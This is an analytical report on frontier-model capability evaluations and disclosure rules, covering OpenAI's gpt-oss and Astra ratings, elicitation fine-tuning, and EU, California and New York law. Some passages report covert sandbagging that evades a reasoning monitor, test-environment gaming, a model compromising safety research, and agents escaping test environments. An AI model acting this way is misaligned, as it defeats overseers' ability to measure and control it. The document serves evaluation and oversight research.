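In July 2025, less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. ChatGPT agent can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. After the decision, OpenAI had to argue that its safeguards would stop novices from getting meaningful help from the system, instead of arguing that the system was incapable of giving it.

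To claim that a model is below a threshold, a developer has to show that g is smaller than the margin T − S. To rate the model at or above the threshold, it only needs its own score S to reach T, and it can also give that rating as a precaution when S is lower. In either case g no longer affects the rating, so outsiders should instead ask how often the safeguards fail, whether monitoring catches the failures, and how well the developer protects the weights from theft.

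A developer that releases a model's weights cannot rely on safeguards to justify the release because, as OpenAI noted in the gpt-oss card, it cannot add protections afterwards. If the fine-tuned gpt-oss had reached High, OpenAI could not have relied on the safeguards it used for ChatGPT agent. But developers of closed models can accept the higher rating when the evidence is unclear and still release the model.

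Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol High in cybersecurity but below Critical, and gave GPT-5.6-Cyber the same rating after testing it before launch. OpenAI therefore still claimed that both models were unable to reach a certain level of capability, but that level was higher than in its earlier claims.

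OpenAI evaluated GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version meant for security work, as well as the general model, which is a step towards what Steven Adler had asked for. But OpenAI designed that version for legitimate researchers, and a developer that wanted an upper bound on the model's capabilities would have trained a copy to be as good at cyberattacks as possible.

By the time Help Net Security published its article on 11 August, OpenAI had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It reached that conclusion after a few days of internal tests, together with expert assessments. A developer can be unable to rule out a capability long before demonstrating it, and OpenAI made its announcement without waiting for proof that Astra had Critical capability.

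OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, went further and rated the model Critical. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, develop working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given a general goal. The table shows how OpenAI's claims have changed since o3.

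| Model | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity | AI self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, April 2025 | Below High | Below High | Below High |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Below High, after fine-tuning | Below High, after fine-tuning | Below High |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | High, below Critical | Critical | Below High |

The change of argument also reverses the effect of some errors. If a model has seen the answers to a test, its score will be too high. That makes it safer to claim that the model lacks a capability, as with any overlap in the gpt-oss biology data, but weakens a claim that it has one. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and OpenAI thought contamination might have helped. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that.

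OpenAI therefore built another version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and also found two previously unreported vulnerabilities. These results are more convincing evidence of hacking ability than the perfect score.

### Astra's High rating and the gpt-oss thresholds

The Astra card gives the thresholds for OpenAI's biology tests. OpenAI had not shown METR these thresholds when METR reviewed gpt-oss in 2025. Four tests relate to the High level. Astra is trained to refuse some of the questions, so OpenAI also reports a score that counts every refusal as correct. The table gives both scores as percentages.

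| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | With refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31 | 55.78 | 63.11 |
| ProtocolQA | 54 | 41.36 | 45.37 |
| Tacit knowledge | 80 | 63.33 | 90.00 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4 | 48.44 | 63.46 |

OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound on performance. It accounts for what refusals could have hidden, but not for what an attacker could achieve with training. The tacit-knowledge test has 60 questions, so the scores are consistent with 38 correct answers, 16 refusals and six mistakes. The adjustment treats all 16 refusals as correct answers but leaves the six mistakes unchanged, and biology training might correct some of those.

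In this case, the assumption about refusals hardly affects the rating. If Astra had answered the 16 questions as accurately as the other 44, it would have scored about 86%, still above the threshold. SecureBio did the equivalent in its own tests by leaving out refused questions.

Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High. The one it missed was for ProtocolQA, a protocol-debugging test that METR had considered especially important to the gpt-oss rating. A score below 54% on that test is evidently no longer enough to keep a model below High. A reviewer's 2025 advice to OpenAI not to rely on ProtocolQA now looks more persuasive.

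OpenAI's rating of o3 also looks more questionable, because OpenAI had rated it below High even though it had shown the same pattern on four biology tests. The two sets of tests were not identical, and OpenAI may have had other reasons, including results from laboratory studies. But the comparison with o3 was part of the case for gpt-oss.

This weakens the case for gpt-oss less than one might expect. The copy OpenAI fine-tuned in biology would probably have passed the current virology threshold, but it fell short by 4.3 points on tacit knowledge, 10.7 on TroubleshootingBench and 25.8 on ProtocolQA. By the standard OpenAI applied to Astra, it would have passed one test of four. An adversary would have had to close two of the three gaps to match Astra's pattern of results. The tacit knowledge gap is only about three questions in 60, so the case now depends mostly on TroubleshootingBench.

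### The claim that Astra is below Critical in biology

At the Critical level, a model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process of making one without human intervention. OpenAI says that Astra does not need to be treated as Critical because it stayed below the thresholds on four tests of biological prediction. For three of them, the card gives scores for both the ordinary model and a helpful-only copy:

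| Test | Threshold | Astra | Helpful-only copy | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of mutations on a human protein, SHP2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Entry of bat coronaviruses into mammalian cells | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 | Not compared here |

The helpful-only copy did slightly better than Astra on two tests and slightly worse on the third, so refusals did not keep the scores down. OpenAI says it uses the higher of the two results on the protein test, which is sensible for measuring the most a model can do. The scores are fairly far from the thresholds.

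Astra came closer to the threshold on the fourth test, which asked it to predict how well variants of a harmless virus used in gene therapy would assemble. It scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.529. Astra received 5,000 labelled examples and could write and run its own programs, but it had only ordinary processors, without the specialised chips used to train large networks. An expert with better hardware could have Astra build a more powerful predictor from the same examples without fine-tuning Astra itself. The two models differ in other abilities, so their near-identical scores suggest that the set-up or the data may be limiting both.

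A test that OpenAI is retiring shows more clearly why low scores can be misleading. The model had to pick the one protein in each group of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. Both Astra and its helpful-only copy scored 0.0%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. If the score is the share of groups answered exactly right, a model that picked one protein at random would get about 20%. The result reflects how the models handled the task more than what they know about proteins. Some earlier checkpoints had worked out the number of correct answers from the name of a setting in the test environment.

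OpenAI chose most of the thresholds for its newer tests using internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It says they were difficult to set and that it expects to change them. The disclosure is still a large improvement on the one for gpt-oss, because outsiders can now calculate the margin T − S and dispute either number.

The card is weaker on g. OpenAI says that it tried a variety of elicitation methods, "including scaffolding and prompting where relevant". The corresponding sentence in the o1 and o3-mini cards also listed custom model training. The word "including" means the list may be incomplete, so the omission does not prove that OpenAI did no such training. OpenAI then repeats that its results are a lower bound and names fine-tuning as one of the things that could bring out more capability.

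For attackers who cannot change Astra's weights, a helpful-only copy with good tools is a reasonable substitute for a fine-tuned one. OpenAI describes encrypting Astra's checkpoints and restricting access to them, which makes theft harder. But attackers' lack of access does not justify leaving fine-tuning out of tests for AI self-improvement. That risk concerns how far a model could speed up AI research, and OpenAI itself is the organisation best able to train the model for that work.

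Fine-tuning could also serve as a check on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably detect covert sandbagging by Astra.

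These tests measured what the model could do when instructed, and OpenAI reports that Astra is generally better aligned than Sol. But any claim that the model is below a threshold assumes that it was trying to do well. Developers can no longer test that assumption by reading the model's reasoning, but they could test it by training the model on correct answers to similar questions. A model that had been hiding knowledge might improve much faster than one that lacked it.

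SecureBio tested Astra before release, including a helpful-only version. Astra's scores on two virology tests, both close to 58%, were the highest SecureBio had seen. On SecureBio's "world-class" biology test, Astra scored 61.6%, six points below GPT-5.6 Sol. The helpful-only version did better than Sol at rebuilding biological AI models from published papers, reaching 83% of the published performance against Sol's 69%. This outside testing gives OpenAI's ratings some independent support. It differs from METR's review of gpt-oss, which assessed methodology.

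### Outside judgements of the 2026 cards

The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, reviewed Anthropic's system card for two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. According to *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because some depend on Anthropic's internal testing frameworks or proprietary methods and others on large computing budgets or settings that the public service does not offer.

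CAISS found similar practices across the industry. It judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI and Google about how its models compared with competitors' and about contamination, meaning test material in the training data. It also criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination. The two judgments are consistent if Anthropic had previously disclosed even more.

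The card includes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. CAISS's sharpest criticism was that Anthropic had reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. It also saw comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

None of these findings in Simula's summary is about fine-tuning. Even if a developer made every benchmark reproducible, outsiders could still be unable to judge how far training might raise the scores. A developer could also describe a fine-tuning run in full but use private tests that nobody else can repeat, as OpenAI partly did with gpt-oss. In one of the findings, CAISS says that Anthropic added a background safeguard that lowers the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider who tests the public model may therefore record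 a low score and have no way to tell that the safeguard caused it.

The Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment in its Summer 2026 index, citing its broader set of evaluations and varied work with external testers. Anthropic led the other five areas. The institute gave failing overall grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. DeepSeek and Mistral both publish model weights, and outsiders most need to know how hard a developer tried to draw out dangerous capabilities in testing when the weights are public.

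## July 2025 to December 2026: what laws and access standards require developers to reveal

Neither the EU's Code of Practice nor the AI laws of California and New York expressly require developers to report how much data or computing power they used for elicitation fine-tuning, or why they stopped. Developers who sign the EU Code must tell a regulator in confidence how they elicited a model's capabilities, and the regulator can ask for more. In California, and in New York from January 2027, large developers need only publish summaries of their risk assessments. Researchers have proposed standards for what outside evaluators should see, but even the highest level of access they propose doesn't include the training logs.

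### Elicitation under the EU Code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", for example by helping people build weapons or carry out large cyberattacks. Under the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train. The European Commission describes the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with the Act. The Code's Safety and Security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. In a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting said they expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 companies.

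In an appendix to that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation methods to minimise the risk that their tests understate what a model can do. The appendix gives fine-tuning as one example, along with scaffolding, tools, prompts and more computing at test time.

Fine-tuning is only an example, so a signatory could leave it out if other methods were good enough. But signatories must also match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their own risk scenarios, which the developer of an open-weight model could hardly do without fine-tuning.

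The rule closely resembles the condition for an upper-bound claim, which is that the developer tried at least as hard as any adversary with resources B. The Code lets the developer choose B. Its rules on protecting weights from theft give figures for one kind of attacker, a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million. The Code gives no such figures for people who might fine-tune a model.

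Signatories must also leave a safety margin that accounts for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. In effect, T − S must exceed the developer's own estimate of g.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' disclosures with this appendix. The practices it records include flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 scores in weapons-related tests, neither of which involves fine-tuning.

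### What the AI Office learns and what the public learns

By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory must send a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these companies. Several of the required contents bear on fine-tuning:

- how the developer elicited the model, and all results relevant to understanding the risk;
- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited;
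- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks;
- the access and resources that the developer gave its own evaluators and any outside ones;
- a detailed case that the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the case would fail.

The developer can redact the report only where national security law requires it. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office considers that the developer is acting in good faith.

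None of these requirements covers the number of training examples, the GPU-hours or the stopping rule. The item on resources comes closest, because under another part of the Code, evaluation teams need adequate compute budgets, including for long runs and reruns. But that refers to evaluation runs, so a developer could report the compute used to test its fine-tuned copy and leave out the compute used to train it. The five samples would show the copy's outputs but not its training data.

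The AI Office can request more information. Signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations, including the strategies behind them, for at least ten years. They must also keep track of key decisions in their risk assessments. A decision to end a training run could well count as one if the model's rating depends on that run.

The AI Act itself does require one of the missing kinds of figure, though for a different purpose. Its Annex XI, reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, requires providers to document the computing resources and time used to train a model. EU lawmakers therefore didn't consider such totals too sensitive for a regulator. But the requirement covers the model the provider offers, and may not extend to a copy trained only for a test.

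The public gets much less information. Signatories need to publish a summary only as far as this is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, though one sentence saying that a fine-tuned copy stayed below the danger threshold might be enough.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, and to recall models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A recall would have little effect on copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so for these models the power to demand information before release matters more. Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that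 AI agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems, which is a separate issue from how well the companies elicited capabilities.

### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 on 29 September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53*, 2025), developers must include fine-tuning when they calculate a model's training compute, but the law doesn't otherwise mention fine-tuning.

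When a large developer releases such a model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can do so in a system card. Releasing weights counts as deployment because the definition includes letting others modify or copy the model. The law encourages developers to follow industry best practice in these disclosures but does not require it. A developer could probably meet the requirement on outside evaluators by naming them and describing their role, without reporting what they recommended.

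*California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, contrasts this with the EU, where developers send similar disclosures directly to regulators. California's Office of Emergency Services does receive confidential summaries of some assessments, but only those covering risks from a developer's internal use of its own models.

Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. If a developer removed its fine-tuning GPU-hours as a trade secret, readers would at least learn from this description that someone had recorded them. But a developer that never included the GPU-hours in its summary has nothing to redact, so it doesn't have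 to mention that they are missing.

SB 53 may do more to hold developers to their promises. A large developer must comply with its own published safety framework, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its general promise to test fine-tuned models and left the change off its list of revisions. Had SB 53 applied then, OpenAI would probably have had to explain the change. California's attorney general could also have sued if OpenAI had broken the promise while it was in effect, with a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. But a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

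SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A company that presented the results of a short, unfinished run as the most anyone could achieve might break this rule, but the attorney general would need the training record to find out. The law bars retaliation against employees who assess these risks and report violations, and they may be the most likely source of the missing figures.

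According to the California State Assembly's *SB 53* analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have required annual outside audits from 2030, but the final law does not. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust third-party verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. Outsiders would rarely recognize a fine-tuning run that ended too early as such a case.

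### New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and nearly identical rules on summaries, outside evaluators and redactions. Fine-tuning again appears only in the calculation of a model's training compute. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version, like California's, omits the third-party audits in earlier drafts.

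The law differs in two useful ways. It requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles matters such as setting and assessing danger thresholds. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. That office could ask for the dataset size, the compute and the stopping rule without new legislation.

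The Frontier Act, a bill in Congress that has not become law, would go further on verification. As introduced, it would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier to check that they followed their frameworks and that the frameworks were adequate. According to a summary of the bill quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, verifiers would have to get "sufficient access to company materials" and report to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A verifier could use that access to inspect a fine-tuning run if it considered the run part of its job.

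### How much access a reviewer would need

The EU Code also requires signatories to have independent outsiders evaluate their models, with some exceptions, and to give them adequate access, information and time. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations but is less specific about access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to fill this gap, each including everything in the level before it.

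| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions to the model, including a helpful-only version and earlier checkpoints | Topics in the training data; brief assertions about the developer's own tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | Detailed description of the developer's test methods | At least 20 business days |
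| AL3 | The model's internal calculations; fine-tuning towards an objective that the evaluator defines | Detailed breakdown of training datasets; full internal test reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues believe AL1 is the minimum under the Code and AL2 is the current state of the art. Outside evaluators have often had less time than either level calls for. They had only one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

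AL2 would let an evaluator try to beat the developer's fine-tuned copy. Success would show that the upper-bound claim was wrong, but failure would be weaker evidence that it was right, because a small team with a month can do much less than a well-funded adversary. OpenAI relied mainly on reinforcement learning for gpt-oss, and its supervised runs did not improve the hacking scores, so an evaluator who could only supply examples for supervised training might not improve them either.

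To check the developer's own run, a reviewer would need some things that the three levels do not list:

| What the reviewer needs | What it would help to settle | Nearest item in the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of every run, including abandoned ones | How much compute the developer used, how many recipes it tried and whether scores had levelled off | Internal test reports at AL3, if they include the logs |
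| A random sample of the training examples, with totals for each source | Whether the data were good, plentiful and close to the tests | The breakdown of datasets at AL3, meant for the model's ordinary training data |
| Permission to fine-tune from the same starting checkpoint | Whether other data or another format would work better | Fine-tuning at AL2 |
| The saved state of the run and the right to continue it | Whether the developer stopped too early | None |

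A competent reviewer could use the first two items to make an informed judgement about the size of g. The reviewer could also test the stopping rule directly by continuing the run, which would require the fine-tuned weights, the training data, the system that scores the model's attempts, and the optimiser state (the record the training algorithm carries from one step to the next).

The hypothetical Runs A and B both ended at 52%. A reviewer could tell them apart by doubling the compute, at a cost of another $20,000 per run. If the earlier trends held, Run A would stay flat and Run B would keep improving, which would show that Run B's developer had stopped too soon.

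With gpt-oss, the public weights already give outsiders most of the model access in AL3, but none of the information about OpenAI's own runs.

### Reporting the conditions of a test

Readers can't easily interpret a reviewer's verdict without knowing what the reviewer saw. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes that every evaluation report cover six subjects: who the evaluators are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. It also proposes that evaluators state their justifications, assumptions and limitations.

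Resources here include compute, time and funding. When a developer evaluates its own model, a full account ought to include the compute it spent on fine-tuning, although the proposal does not mention that case. STREAM, the reporting standard for biology and chemistry benchmarks, has no equivalent requirement.

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports by developers and outside evaluators from 0 to 2 on how thoroughly they covered each subject. The reports averaged 1.15 for methods but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid evaluators. OpenAI's system cards for o1 and o3-mini scored above average on access and resources, with 1 each. The scores measure only how thorough the reporting was, so an evaluator who explained that nobody had reviewed its work could still get full marks for covering review.

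### The gpt-oss disclosures under each rule

gpt-oss was probably too small for the strictest rules. OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the 16-bit precision often used in training, or twice that at 8-bit precision. The total could therefore be no more than about 1.5 × 10²⁵, less than a sixth of the threshold in California and New York, unless the reported hours omit most of the training. The model could have passed the EU's lower threshold only by using 8-bit precision and keeping the chips above two-thirds of their maximum speed throughout, which is unlikely.

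The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk, and it says that autonomy and tool use can be decisive. OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025, three days too late to get the extra two years that the AI Act gives older models to comply.

Suppose instead that a large developer had signed the EU Code and released a bigger open-weight model that exceeded all the thresholds. Suppose also that the developer had fine-tuned a copy of the model for biology and hacking, and reported only the kinds of detail in the gpt-oss paper.

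| Rule or standard | Would this be enough? | Who would learn the missing figures? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code, public summary | Probably | Nobody |
| EU Code, Model Report | No, because it lacks the safety margin and the evaluators' resources | The AI Office, but perhaps only if it asks |
| SB 53 | Probably, on this point | Nobody, unless an employee reports a problem or the attorney general investigates |
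| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably, on this point | Nobody, unless the new office adds a requirement |
| AL3 | No, because evaluators would also need internal reports and transcripts | Outside evaluators, if the reports contain the figures |
| Audit Cards | Only in part, because compute is missing | The public, if the developer reports its resources in full |

Signatories must define measurable levels of risk and justify their safety margins, so the AI Office should also be able to see how far the developer thought the model was from being dangerous. METR did not learn this when it reviewed gpt-oss. But the AI Act requires the Office to protect confidential information, and outsiders would have to trust it to ask the right questions.

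METR's review alone would not have met the Code's requirement for outside evaluation, because METR examined OpenAI's method and ran no tests. SecureBio's tests might have met it, if SecureBio had enough time and access. The Code requires outsiders to test the model but does not require anyone outside the company, apart from the regulator, to examine how the developer ran its own tests.

### Trade secrets, hazards and stolen weights

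Charnock and colleagues write that developers might resist giving outsiders more access partly because evaluators could learn trade secrets. Some forms of access let evaluators work out details of a model's architecture, and people who review several companies may carry know-how from one to another. Companies in other industries face the same problem with auditors, and they use nondisclosure agreements, temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and records of who opened each file.

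These measures could protect a developer's training settings and the way it rewards a model, but they are hardly necessary for a rough range of GPU-hours. Nondisclosure agreements can also restrict what reviewers publish. METR's agreement gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account of the review. The EU Code says that outside evaluators should keep control over publishing their findings, but only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a strict agreement could still keep criticism from the public.

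The objection that disclosure could be hazardous, which OpenAI also raised about its gpt-oss paper, is stronger for biology data. Charnock and colleagues accept that leaked fine-tuning datasets could aid misuse. They suggest removing sensitive material that is not essential to the results, and showing high-risk reports only to evaluators with strong security. A reviewer could read a random sample of training examples in a secure room and publish only the totals and a judgement of the examples' quality.

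Weight security is a serious concern for closed models, since deep access may help a dishonest evaluator reconstruct parts of a model. The original gpt-oss weights are public, but those of its fine-tuned copies are secret, and a reviewer would need those copies to continue the training. The developer could keep them on its own computers and have its staff extend the run while the reviewer watched the scores.

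Outside reviews also take up staff time and can delay a release. A model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluators test a different version from the one released. Charnock and colleagues recommend common standards and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden, and think developers could offer AL2 today. Sharing the log of a finished run would take far less time than hosting a month of outside tests, and the log would still describe that run if the model later changed.
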